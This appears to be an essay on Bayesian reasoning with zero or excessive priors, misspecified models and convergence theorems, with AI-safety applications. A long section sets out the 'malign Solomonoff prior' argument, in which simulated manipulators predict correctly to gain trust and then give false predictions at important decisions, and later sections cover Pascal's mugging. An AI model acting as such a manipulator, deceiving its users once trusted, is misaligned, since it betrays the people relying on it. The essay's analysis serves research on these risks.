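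Ann is right to assign zero probability to the double-headed coin only if she can't have misread the toss. Suppose she mistakes a head for a tail once in a thousand tosses. After ten heads, the odds are about 512 to 1 in favor of the double-headed coin. An apparent tail is 500 times more probable with a fair coin, so seeing one makes the odds roughly even. If she treated that observation as infallible, she would rule out a hypothesis that should still have a probability of about one half.

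### Evidence that had probability zero

If the evidence E has a probability of zero, then P(H and E) is also zero for any hypothesis H, and Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that has this problem when it reasons about itself. The agent knows it won't take a certain action, so it gives that action a probability of zero and can't calculate what would happen if it did take it.

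A machine that only watches can get stuck in the same way if it has too few hypotheses. Without its coin-toss program, the earlier toy mixture would have no posterior after data that began 1, 0, because both of its other programs give those data zero probability. The Solomonoff prior avoids this because it gives every finite string a positive probability.

Sometimes a conditional probability has a sensible value even though the formula gives none. Suppose a spinner stops at a random point on a scale from 0 to 1, and a friend reports that it stopped at exactly 0.3 or exactly 0.6. Each exact point had a probability of zero, but most people would now give 0.3 a probability of one half. Hájek (2003) argues in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that the formula is not an adequate account of conditional probability because it gives no answer in such cases. He would take conditional probability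 as basic and use the ratio only as a constraint where it applies. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi both developed theories of this kind, in which P(H | E) can have any value from 0 to 1 when H and E both have probability zero.

For the spinner, we can get a value by replacing each exact point with a narrow window around it and letting the windows shrink. If the windows are equally wide, 0.3 and 0.6 each have a probability of one half. If the window around 0.6 is always twice as wide as the one around 0.3, the probability of 0.3 is one third. An AI that reads the spinner through an instrument would therefore need to know how the instrument rounds.

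### Three kinds of zero

A hypothesis can have a prior of zero because someone judged it impossible, because it is a single point in a continuum, or because the reasoner has no way to express it.

Ben could describe the double-headed coin, but he gave it a prior of zero because he judged it impossible. This is the easiest kind of zero to repair, since a weight of 2^-20 would have made his other predictions almost no worse. Once he has started updating, though, Bayes' rule can't raise the zero. Someone has to edit the prior and rerun the updates from the beginning, which requires the original data. An AI that kept its posterior but threw away the data could not do this, because the posterior doesn't record how well the excluded hypothesis would have predicted.

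Lindley's rule allows a prior of zero for contradictions. But a reasoner can be wrong about which statements are contradictory, so a stricter version of the rule also applies to statements of arithmetic and logic.

A prior of zero is usually harmless, however, when the hypothesis is a single point in a continuum. Suppose a coin's probability of heads, its bias, could be anything from 0 to 1, and a reasoner spreads its prior evenly over that range, so that every exact bias has a prior of zero. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the probability that the bias is exactly 0.6 is still zero, but the probability that it lies between 0.57 and 0.63 has risen from 6% to about 95%, so the reasoner has learned enough to predict future tosses.

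The zero matters only if the exact value is special. Someone might have good reason to think the coin is perfectly fair, but an evenly spread prior would never let them become confident of it. They can fix this by giving that value positive probability, say one half on a bias of exactly 0.5, and spreading the other half evenly. If 1,000 tosses then give 500 heads, the odds in favour of perfect fairness rise from even to about 25 to 1. A prior can give positive probability to only countably many exact values, so most must stay at zero.

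A reasoner can't assign a positive prior to a hypothesis it can't express. This is why the Solomonoff prior gives a halting oracle zero probability. A crop forecaster whose model has no variable for volcanic ash has the same problem. The reasoner can adopt a richer language or reserve some probability for hypotheses that nobody has stated, but Dai's arguments suggest that any one formal language will still leave something out.

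Demski and Garrabrant think every agent inside the world it models has this problem. An exact model of the world would include an exact model of the agent, which can't fit inside the agent's own head. On their view, the true world is normally missing from a real machine's hypothesis space, so realizability, the assumption that the true world has a positive prior, is false from the start.

### What the reasoner believes instead

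Bayes' rule goes on dividing up the probability when the truth is missing, and the usual result is that the least bad hypothesis wins. The standard measure of badness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P is the true distribution of an observation and Q is a hypothesis about it, the divergence in bits is:

D(P || Q) = Σ P(x) × log2 [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x. The divergence is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with Q when the truth is P, and it is zero only if P and Q agree. The log-odds in favor of a hypothesis with a smaller divergence over one with a larger divergence grow at a steady average rate, because each observation changes them by the difference in log loss.

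Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior eventually concentrates on the available hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), there is only one such hypothesis for a large class of well-behaved distributions. There can also be several, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles among them.

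*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a coin example that covers both outcomes. A reasoner believes that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8 and gives each value a prior of one half. Each head is four times as probable under 0.8 as under 0.2, so it adds 2 bits to the log-odds of 0.8, and each tail subtracts 2 bits.

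Suppose the true bias is 0.6, which has a prior of zero. Then:

D(0.6 || 0.8) = 0.6 × log2(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log2(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.15 bits

D(0.6 || 0.2) = 0.6 × log2(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × log2(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.55 bits

The hypothesis 0.8 is closer to the true bias of 0.6 and gains 0.4 bits per toss on average. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the reasoner gives it odds of about a trillion to one. The reasoner then gives the next toss an 80% chance of heads when the real chance is 60%, and more tosses will not correct this. It also learns more slowly than it would with a correct hypothesis. After 50 tosses, there is still about a 10% chance that 0.8 is not the more probable hypothesis, compared with less than one in 10,000 if the bias were 0.8.

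Now suppose the coin is fair. Both hypotheses have a divergence of about 0.32 bits, so neither is better. The log-odds depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up, as the table shows.

| Heads minus tails | Probability of bias 0.8 | Predicted chance of heads | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.1% | 20.1% | 50% |
| −2 | 5.9% | 23.5% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 76.5% | 50% |
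| 5 | 99.9% | 79.9% | 50% |

With a fair coin, this difference keeps returning to zero but strays further from it over time. The reasoner therefore keeps switching between near certainty in one bias and near certainty in the other. After 100 tosses, there is about a 37% chance that it favours one of the two equally bad hypotheses by more than a million to one. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 32% chance that the odds exceed 2^200 to one.

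The regret bound still holds throughout, so the reasoner never falls more than 1 bit behind the better of its two hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant accept that guarantee but list failures it doesn't prevent when the true hypothesis is not among those the reasoner considers. The posterior can oscillate forever, as it does here, the probabilities may be badly calibrated, estimates of even a basic quantity like an average can be arbitrarily wrong, and the reasoner may fail to identify causes.

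Allowing every bias between 0.2 and 0.8 would solve the problem for this coin, but in general, filling the gaps between hypotheses is not enough. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that for learning to be as fast as with a correct model, a hypothesis space must also include every weighted average of its members' probabilities, which is impractical for most real models.

### When more hypotheses make things worse

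*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result about the closest hypothesis to very large hypothesis spaces. But Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by example that the result needs further assumptions beyond the usual one that the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen ran experiments on how badly an ordinary method can do when the extra assumptions fail.

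The task was linear regression, in which a reasoner predicts a number Y from a list of input numbers. The models in the hypothesis space used from zero to 50 inputs in one experiment and from zero to 100 in another. In every model, the random noise in Y had the same variance whatever the input values.

In the control condition, Y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1/40 everywhere. In the other condition, a fair coin flip decided whether each data point followed the same rule with a noise variance of 1/20 or had Y and all the inputs set to exactly zero. The average variance was still 1/40, and the four-input model with the right coefficients was still the closest hypothesis and had a positive prior. But no model in the space allowed for noise that disappears when all the inputs are zero.

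With the control data, standard Bayesian learning did very well, and adding 50 useless inputs made almost no difference. With the altered data, on average over 30 runs, it gave too much weight to models with too many inputs, made large squared errors and overstated its accuracy. It recovered only with very large samples, and needed much larger ones with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen think this strongly suggests that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs, though they haven't proved this for regression.

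The points at zero cause trouble when models are averaged, even though they lie exactly on the correct line. Complicated models agree at zero and disagree elsewhere, so an average over many of them gives sharp predictions at zero and vague ones elsewhere. The average therefore fits the uneven noise better than any single model can, and has a lower log loss than the closest hypothesis. Bayes' rule favors the average because of this lower log loss, even though its squared errors are worse.

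Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to weaken the evidence. They raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η at 1, this is Bayes' rule, and with η at 0.4, ten bits of evidence count as four. SafeBayes chooses η by checking how well different values would have predicted the data so far. In a smaller demonstration with 100 data points, it chose about 0.4 and fitted the data well. In the main experiments, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes on the control data and far better on the altered data. It needed about twice as many altered points as control points to reach the same accuracy, as expected, since half of the altered points carry almost no information. Choosing η by a standard Bayesian method failed.

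They describe their own data as "evilly" chosen and leave open how often real data behave this way. They also say that standard Bayes is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss. A learning rate can't repair a prior of zero, since zero times any likelihood is still zero. It only keeps the reasoner from committing too quickly to one of its wrong hypotheses.

### Whether a rational prior may contain zeros

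A prior is regular if it gives every possibility a probability above zero. Hájek names Rudolf Carnap, Harold Jeffreys and Robert Stalnaker among those who have proposed that rational priors must be regular, and Bruno de Finetti and Isaac Levi among the opponents. The philosopher David Lewis gave two reasons for the requirement in 1980. Easwaran (2014) rejects both in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*.

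There are two reasons to give every possibility a positive prior. The first is that a reasoner should be able to update on anything it might learn, and the ratio formula for conditional probability works only for evidence with a positive probability. The second is that no evidence can raise a prior of zero. In Lindley's example, someone who gives zero probability to the moon being made of green cheese would be unmoved even by astronauts returning with samples of the cheese. Lewis wrote that someone with a zero in their prior would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence".

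Easwaran answers that both reasons depend on the ratio formula, which Popper's theory and others don't use. In those theories, the spinner's stopping at exactly 0.3 can have a prior of zero, and a reasoner who learns that it stopped at 0.3 or 0.6 can still raise that probability to one half. A defender of regularity might reply that nobody receives infinitely precise evidence. In that case, Easwaran says, withholding belief in the exact value isn't stubborn, because nothing anyone could learn would support that belief strongly enough.

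This is a good answer for points in a continuum, but it doesn't help someone who gives the green cheese hypothesis a prior of zero. There is a positive probability that astronauts will return with samples of the cheese, and that evidence ought to be persuasive. Easwaran's examples are propositions for which any positive real number would be too high, but one in a million is not obviously too high for green cheese. Lindley's advice therefore still applies to any hypothesis that ordinary evidence could make probable.

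Hájek points to two limits on regularity. The countability limit rules out a regular prior over a continuum if probabilities are real numbers. Updating also destroys regularity, because learning E raises its probability to 1 and lowers the probability of its negation to 0. Lewis avoids the second problem by requiring regularity only of a reasoner's initial prior, before any observations. Easwaran suggests avoiding the same problem by treating whatever the evidence has excluded as no longer possible for that reasoner.

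To get around the limit on real numbers, Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed infinitesimal probabilities. In the 1960s, Abraham Robinson had shown that there are consistent number systems, called the hyperreals, that contain positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. An exact point on the spinner's scale could have one of these numbers as its probability, which would distinguish it from an impossibility.

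Replacing zero with an infinitesimal prior does not remove the stubbornness, however. Easwaran shows that the proof for zero also works for infinitesimals. If P(H) is an infinitesimal ε, then P(H | E) is at most ε/P(E), which is still infinitesimal for any evidence with an ordinary positive probability. If three astronauts' samples each multiplied the odds of green cheese by 1,000, the odds would be a billion times higher but still smaller than one in a trillion. For an AI to learn about halting oracles or irreducible minds, its prior must give those hypotheses positive real probabilities.

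Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimal probabilities can't even distinguish possible events from impossible ones. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let p be the probability that every toss lands heads, and q the probability that every toss from the second onward does. The first toss is independent of the rest, so p = q/2. Suppose a second fair coin is also tossed once a second forever, starting at the moment of the first coin's second toss. Its probability of always landing heads should be p, because it makes no difference when the tossing starts. It should also be q, because from that moment the two coins go through the same process. So p = q, and therefore p = p/2, which only zero satisfies. An infinitesimal doesn't, because half of it is a smaller infinitesimal.

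In *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, Howson (2019) disputes the premise that two events with the same structure must be equally probable. A defender of regularity has a reason to deny it here, because "heads from the second toss onward" includes the outcome where every toss lands heads and also the one where only the first lands tails, so it should be more probable than "heads on every toss". In *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) develop a theory of this kind, which combines regularity with a rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities, and reply to Williamson and Easwaran.

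A probability is regular if it gives every possible outcome a chance above zero. Regularity can conflict with symmetry, as a circular spinner illustrates. If we mark a point on the circle, then another one radian further round, and so on forever, no two marks coincide. Rotating the whole set by one radian moves each mark to the next one's place, which leaves the same set without its first point. A regular probability must be lower for the rotated set because it lacks one of the original outcomes, even though the two sets differ only by a rotation. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* proves a result of this kind for simple sets of outcomes and concludes that physical laws that are the same at every place and time can't determine regular chances.

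Infinitesimals face other objections. *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2022) proves that if there are enough possibilities, no regular assignment exists even with hyperreal values. Pruss (2018), in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, describes the complaint that nobody can specify a particular hyperreal system, so the choice of values is arbitrary. Hájek makes this complaint tentatively and Easwaran more firmly. Easwaran also thinks infinitesimals are unnecessary, because a reasoner's set of possibilities already distinguishes possible events with probability zero from impossible ones. For example, stopping at 0.3 belongs to that set and stopping at 2 doesn't, though both have probability zero. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, offers a counterexample to using subset relations to rank events by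 probability. These relations correctly rank possible events above impossible ones but give wrong rankings in other cases.

Much of this dispute concerns infinite sequences of tosses and perfectly precise spinners. Pruss (2021) remarks in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* that these don't come up in scientific practice. He argues that the cases that do come up need only ordinary probabilities and a prior with "enough" regularity. For example, the lump of probability on a perfectly fair coin gives a positive prior to the one exact value that someone has a reason to believe in and leaves each neighbouring value at zero.

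## How evidence corrects a prior that is too high

Glomerulus also claimed that evidence will correct a prior that is slightly too high. For a reasoner that only predicts, this is true even of priors that are far too high, and there is an exact limit on how much the mistake can add to the total loss over all predictions. But this limit doesn't guarantee that the correction comes in time, or that a tiny leftover probability won't lead to a bad decision.

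### What the excess costs

Two blue pictures were enough to correct the AI that started 99% sure the sky was orange. We can also measure its mistake in log loss. Suppose a blue picture is practically certain if the sky is blue and has a probability of 0.001 if the sky is orange.

| Blue picture | Probability of orange beforehand | Probability given to a blue picture | Log loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
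| First | 99% | 1.1% | 6.508 bits | 6.508 bits |
| Second | 9% | 91% | 0.136 bits | 6.644 bits |
| Third | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.0001 bits | 6.644 bits |

An AI that knew the colour from the start would lose nothing. This AI's total loss never exceeds log2(100), or about 6.64 bits, and almost all of it comes from the first picture.

The same limit holds in general. Suppose false hypotheses take up a share d of the prior, and let G be the mixture of all the other hypotheses, with their weights scaled up to total 1. The full mixture gives any data x a probability of at least (1 − d) × G(x), because the false hypotheses can't contribute less than zero. Taking logarithms, as in the proof of the regret bound, gives:

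extra loss from the false hypotheses ≤ −log2(1 − d)

If d is 1%, the extra loss is at most 0.0145 bits over the reasoner's whole life. If d is 50%, it is at most 1 bit, and if d is 99%, at most 6.6 bits. Even a reasoner that leaves the other hypotheses only one millionth of the prior probability loses at most 20 extra bits.

This makes an overly high prior on Bensinger's witch seem fairly harmless. Suppose her mind should have a prior of 2^-1,000,000, as in Plain, but an AI gives it 2^-10, as in Folk. The prior is too high by a factor of 2^999,990, yet the extra loss is at most 0.0014 bits. If the AI instead compares only the witch and the warm shelf, and starts out favoring the witch by 191 bits, about 20 observations as strong as a blue picture will make the shelf more probable.

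The loss from a prior of zero has no such limit. An AI that gives a prior of zero to every sky color except orange will assign each blue picture a probability of 0.001 forever. It loses about 10 bits per picture, which adds up to almost 10,000 bits after a thousand pictures. If only log loss matters, a reasoner that can't decide whether an odd hypothesis deserves zero or one percent should therefore choose one percent.

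### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his predictor's errors die out if a computable process generates the data. The proof takes the regret bound and averages it over the data that the true distribution μ would produce. If μ has weight w in the mixture, the expected total extra loss is at most −log2 w. The expected extra loss at each step is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so a good step can't hide a bad one. For a prediction with two outcomes, the squared difference between two probabilities is at most 0.35 times their divergence in bits. Adding up the steps gives:

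expected sum of squared errors ≤ 0.35 × (−log2 w)

The error at each step is the difference between the mixture's probability for the next bit and the true probability. With Solomonoff's weights, the true distribution has prior weight w, and −log2 w is its complexity in bits. If that complexity is 1,000 bits, the squared errors add up to at most about 350 on average, however long the data run, so the errors must shrink towards zero. An error of one half adds a quarter to that sum, so errors that large can happen at most about 1,400 times on average. If false hypotheses then take 99% of the prior and the other weights are scaled down to make room, w falls by a factor of 100. The limit on the sum rises by only 2.3, which allows about nine more errors of one half.

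*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) identifies the inequality behind the regret bound as the key to Solomonoff's strong convergence results.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a broader theorem in 1962. Suppose a reasoner gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true distribution, including events that concern the entire infinite future. Then, with true probability 1, the largest gap between the reasoner's probability for any future event and the true probability goes to zero as observations accumulate. Sterkenburg uses this theorem to show that if a hypothesis in a mixture is true, the mixture's predictions converge to that hypothesis's predictions. He also mentions a reading about agreement between reasoners, on which someone who fully believes one hypothesis in the mixture must be certain that the mixture's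 predictions will approach their own.

Reasoners can easily violate the theorem's condition. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy and her host discuss a reasoner that treats every second bit of a sequence as a fair coin toss, when only a third of those bits are 1s. The reasoner gives zero probability to the event "in the long run, a third of these bits are 1s", which has a true probability of 1. It loses about 0.08 bits on each such bit and never improves.

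A reasoner that breaks the condition can still predict well. The reasoner that spread its prior evenly over a coin's possible biases learns to predict the tosses, even though it breaks the condition by giving probability zero to every exact long-run frequency of heads.

These guarantees hold only if the truth has positive weight, and then only with probability 1 or on average, so they don't cover every sequence. Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, although they do converge on data from a computable source. The theorems also don't limit how late errors can occur. A reasoner limited to 1,400 large errors could make the last of them after a billion good predictions.

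### Hypotheses that evidence can't separate

If two hypotheses always make the same predictions, as Carrier's two souls do, evidence never changes their odds. An AI that gives the soul without parts 99 times the prior of the other will still put the odds at 99 to 1 after a lifetime of evidence. This is compatible with the convergence theorems, because they concern predictions and the AI's predictions are perfect. The excess prior matters only if the AI acts on the difference between the two souls, for example because its goals give more value to souls without parts.

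Hypotheses that agree with the truth except on one occasion are harder to dismiss. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses each say that the witch will sour the milk on exactly one of the next 1,000 days, a different day for each hypothesis. Each has a prior of 0.09%, so together they have 90%. The other 10% goes to the truth, that she never will. Each quiet day refutes just one hypothesis, so after 500 quiet days the AI still thinks there is an 82% chance that she will sour the milk on one of the remaining days, and after 900 quiet days a 47% chance. If the same 90% had gone to a single hypothesis that predicts sour milk on half of all days, that hypothesis's probability would have fallen below 1% after ten quiet days. The total log loss over the 1,000 days is about 3.3 bits in both cases.

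Small overestimates can therefore add up to a large one that lasts for years. The loss within one prior is still limited, because the false hypotheses' shares can't total more than 1. But an AI that keeps a separate prior for each question has a separate limit for each. If it answers a million unrelated questions and gives false hypotheses 1% of the prior every time, it can lose 14,500 bits in total.

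A limit on total loss also gives little protection when one prediction matters much more than the rest. Suppose a false hypothesis about a chemical plant makes the same predictions as the true one for a million observations, then wrongly predicts that a certain valve is safe to open. The million observations don't change the odds between the two hypotheses, so if the false one started at 99%, the AI is still 99% sure that the valve is safe. It discovers its mistake only after opening the valve, yet its extra loss is 6.6 bits, which is within the limit.

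A complexity penalty usually lowers the prior of such hypotheses, because a program that switches from true predictions to false ones has to specify the switch. Picking one moment out of a million takes about 20 bits, or fewer if the moment is easy to describe. But a program may be able to switch at the worst moment without containing any code for the switch.

### Simulated manipulators in the Solomonoff prior

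In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior gives a lot of weight to programs that contain intelligent beings who want to manipulate whoever uses the prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the argument in full.

Xu notes that the Solomonoff prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, so a short program can simulate a whole universe from its beginning. Several programs could predict what a certain person will type next. One simulates the person's surroundings, another the Earth, and a third our whole universe. A fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and send out what the person types. If the fourth program is among the shortest, the inhabitants of that different universe control a large part of the prediction.

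They might well use that control. If their physics is simple, they can work out that programs containing them carry weight in Solomonoff predictors elsewhere. They can look for a simple channel through which such a program might print its output, such as the state of one location at regular intervals. They can then control that location, printing correct predictions to keep their weight and something else when the user faces an important decision. In Xu's example, the user asks the predictor what program to write and run next, and the manipulators would prefer one that serves their own values.

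Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The rules might take 4 bytes, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life 8, and the output channel 2. Xu estimates a total of roughly 16 bytes, with a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000. Identifying an important decision made with this prior might take a million bytes of observations, so the manipulators' universe would be a small part of any program that fits those observations. The estimate for the starting pattern is the least certain, since nobody has found one that leads to intelligent life.

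The manipulators can also concentrate their efforts. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours them, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence. If they ignore all the others, they can give the remaining cases 10^9 to 10^12 times as much of their predictive weight, a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

Bridge hypotheses might give the manipulators a larger advantage. An ordinary program for our universe also needs a bridge to the AI's camera, and that bridge may be long. The manipulators can choose an observer to imitate because its decisions matter, so their program doesn't need to pick it out from everything else in the universe. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, more or less reduces the dispute to whether the manipulators' laws of physics take more bits to write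 down than a pointer to our planet and predictor.

Nobody knows how long either program is, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the ordinary program needs 2,000 bits for our laws and 10,000 for the bridge to the AI's camera, or 12,000 in total. The manipulators' program needs 1,000 bits for their universe and output channel, the same 2,000 to select our laws from all those they might simulate, and 60 to select this AI from a billion billion important observers. That is 3,060 bits, so the manipulators' program is almost 9,000 bits shorter and starts with the higher prior. If the bridge took only 800 bits, the ordinary program would total 2,800 bits and be the shorter one by 260.

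Wyeth used to think that this wasn't an attack, because if a good prior gives high probability to being in a simulation, then perhaps we should too. He changed his mind somewhat because the Solomonoff prior ignores the fact that a physical machine is doing the predicting, although anything that reasons about our universe is part of it. On this account, the manipulators' prior is too high because the Solomonoff prior treats the observations as if they could as easily come from the inside of a star as from a robot. The robot's observations then seem to need a special explanation, which the manipulators provide.

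A review in the comments on Xu's essay argues that the problem would affect any AI that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can reason about which civilisations would simulate it, not just one that uses Solomonoff's method. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) also holds that the reasoning doesn't require Solomonoff induction.

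### Objections to the manipulators

An obvious objection is that a predictor that is honest at first and treacherous later must be longer than one that is always honest. Xu replies that the program contains only simple laws, and the inhabitants work out the treacherous strategy for themselves. The switch therefore doesn't make the program longer. This seems a good answer, though it assumes that simple laws would produce beings with such an unusual ambition.

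The regret bound doesn't exclude manipulative programs either. One commenter on Wyeth's essay suggested a computable predictor that gives equal weight to all programs below a certain length and running time. Its total loss is also bounded, which the commenter took as a sign that it would behave sanely. Another commenter replied that a manipulative program can stay well within any such bound because, as in the valve problem, it needs only a few false predictions and can choose when to make them.

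A more technical objection, about the output channel, comes up in the comments on *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, where Christiano describes a civilisation that spends billions of years studying how to influence Solomonoff predictors. A critic answers that the inhabitants can observe their own physics but not the rule that determines what the underlying machine prints. If there are 80 instructions and each could print 0, print 1 or do nothing, there are 3^80 possible rules, so picking the right one takes about 127 bits. The critic argues that the inhabitants can't do better than chance, however intelligent they are, because nothing in their world is evidence about the rule.

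Christiano replies that the manipulators don't have to find the right rule. They can ignore the rules they can't influence and act on many of the others at once, for example by arranging matter in star-sized clumps or producing collisions of unprecedented energy. The explanation involving manipulators only has to be more probable than the ordinary one, in which the program happens to print the readings of a camera built without any thought for the machine underneath, and very few rules would print those readings either. This is the right comparison, but Christiano's confidence that the explanation involving manipulators would be more probable rests on intuitions about fractions that no one has calculated.

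*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) argues that the manipulators can influence the Solomonoff prior but can't understand it well enough to benefit. They live inside a computable program, so they can't calculate the prior or simulate anyone who uses it. They can only simulate people who use a practical approximation, and they can't influence that approximation because it would favour programs that run fast. A program that has to simulate a whole universe first is extremely slow.

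A commenter thought that approximate knowledge would be enough, since an expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government decides whom to trust, and exploit that, without simulating the government. The essay's author replied that small approximations sometimes change a system's behaviour completely, as with the thin layer of air next to a wing, and that problems involving self-reference may be like this. The commenter's objection is strongest against the claim that real machines are in danger. Xu also says that the argument might not matter in practice because the prior is so hard to compute.

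There may also be many groups of manipulators whose influence cancels out. Xu replies that a hypothesis's prior weight falls exponentially with its length, so one simple universe might dominate any given decision. A hundred equally powerful groups could also avoid interfering with one another by each intervening with a probability of 1%.

Wyeth lists many obstacles to manipulating the predictor. The manipulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have a lot of computing power to spare. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, and may have to coordinate with rivals they can't easily predict. Each important moment that passes without interference rules out the hypothesis that they would interfere at that moment. Moments with short descriptions become rarer, so the predictor should eventually learn that nobody is interfering,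 though Wyeth warns that this could take many years. Dai counters that simulators can keep starting new simulations from the present state of the untouched world, so their combined weight needn't fall.

Wyeth concludes that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. That seems reasonable, since every step in the argument for malignity is possible but several depend on quantities that nobody can estimate. The argument still shows that good convergence theorems aren't enough to make a predictor safe to act on.

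### Small probabilities of enormous payoffs

An agent can also make bad decisions after evidence has almost eliminated a false hypothesis. In 2007, Yudkowsky described a problem he called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it.

Suppose the stranger threatens to kill 3^^^3 people (the tower of 7.6 trillion 3s from Dai's argument), and an AI gives the threat a probability of 2^-1,000. Even if the right probability is zero, this estimate adds less than 10^-300 bits to the AI's expected prediction loss. But the expected number of deaths is 3^^^3 × 2^-1,000, which is still far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so an AI that minimises expected deaths will hand over the money.

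A complexity penalty doesn't prevent this, because huge numbers can have short descriptions. Each extra bit of description only halves the prior, while the busy beaver numbers from Dai's betting game grow far faster than the prior shrinks. More evidence doesn't help either, because the AI would need about log2(3^^^3) bits of evidence against the threat to bring the expected deaths below one. That number is itself a tower of 3s only one level shorter than 3^^^3, which is more bits than any camera will ever record.

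The mugger could be one of the simulated manipulators. A commenter on Wyeth's essay describes an agent that suspects a demon is simulating it and will impose an unimaginable loss unless it obeys. Wyeth points out that experience corrects belief in false promises more easily than belief in false threats. The agent gets evidence against a promise when the reward doesn't arrive, but a threat against disobedience may go untested as long as the agent obeys. Another commenter replies that the agent may discover even a broken promise too late if it first had to do something irreversible, such as hand over all its power.

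The simplest remedy is to limit how much any outcome can matter. If the best and worst outcomes differ by R, then overestimating a probability by δ changes an action's expected value by at most δ × R. If R is a million dollars and δ is 2^-40, the error is at most about a ten-thousandth of a cent. But an agent near its limit becomes almost indifferent to further harm, even when the harm is real.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the prior instead. Few people can decide the fate of N others, so the prior for being one of them should be roughly 1/N or less. The expected number of deaths then stays at about one, however large a number the stranger names. For ordinary numbers this is a mild correction, since 30 bits of evidence would persuade the AI that a billion lives depend on it. For 3^^^3 lives, the number of bits it would need is still a tower of 3s, so the prior is positive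 but in practice as hard to correct as a prior of zero.

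## When a wrong prior stops an agent from gathering evidence

An AI that starts out 99% sure the sky is orange soon learns otherwise, because it receives pictures of a blue sky whatever it does. But an agent that chooses its own actions also chooses much of its evidence, so a false belief can keep it from making the observations that would correct that belief. Its predictions can then be perfect while its actions stay bad, even if none of its priors is zero.

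### AIXI and the untested fear

The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 to extend Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is now an environment, which gives probabilities for what the agent will receive after any sequence of actions. AIXI mixes all the environments in its hypothesis space:

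ξ(e | a) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e | a)

Here e is the sequence of observations and rewards, a is the sequence of actions, and w(ν) is the prior of environment ν, which is higher for environments with shorter programs. AIXI takes the actions that maximise expected reward under this mixture, with later rewards counting for less. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the Bayes-optimal agent for the prior w.

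This calculation includes the value of information. AIXI will run an experiment if it expects knowing the result to increase its total reward, but that expectation also comes from its prior.

Suppose an agent can either take a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 per step or press a button it has never pressed. It assigns a prior probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that pressing the button once makes the reward 0 forever, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it makes the reward 1 forever. The table shows the average future reward from each action.

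| Action | If the fear is true | If the fear is false | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Press the button | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The agent plays safe and receives 0.5. Both hypotheses predicted this with certainty, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent's probability for the feared hypothesis stays at 0.9. Its beliefs never change, so it still plays safe after a million steps. If the feared hypothesis is false, the agent gives up half of the available reward forever, even though its log loss is zero.

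Any fear above 0.5 has this effect, but an agent with a fear of 0.49 presses the button and learns the truth at once. A reasoner that only watched someone else press the button would also learn the truth at once, however strong its fear.

The result depends partly on the permanent penalty. Suppose instead that a failed test forfeits only one step's reward, after which the agent can return to the safe action, and that each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before. Pressing is then worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.55, which is more than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent tests. It would test whenever it put the probability of failure below about 99%.

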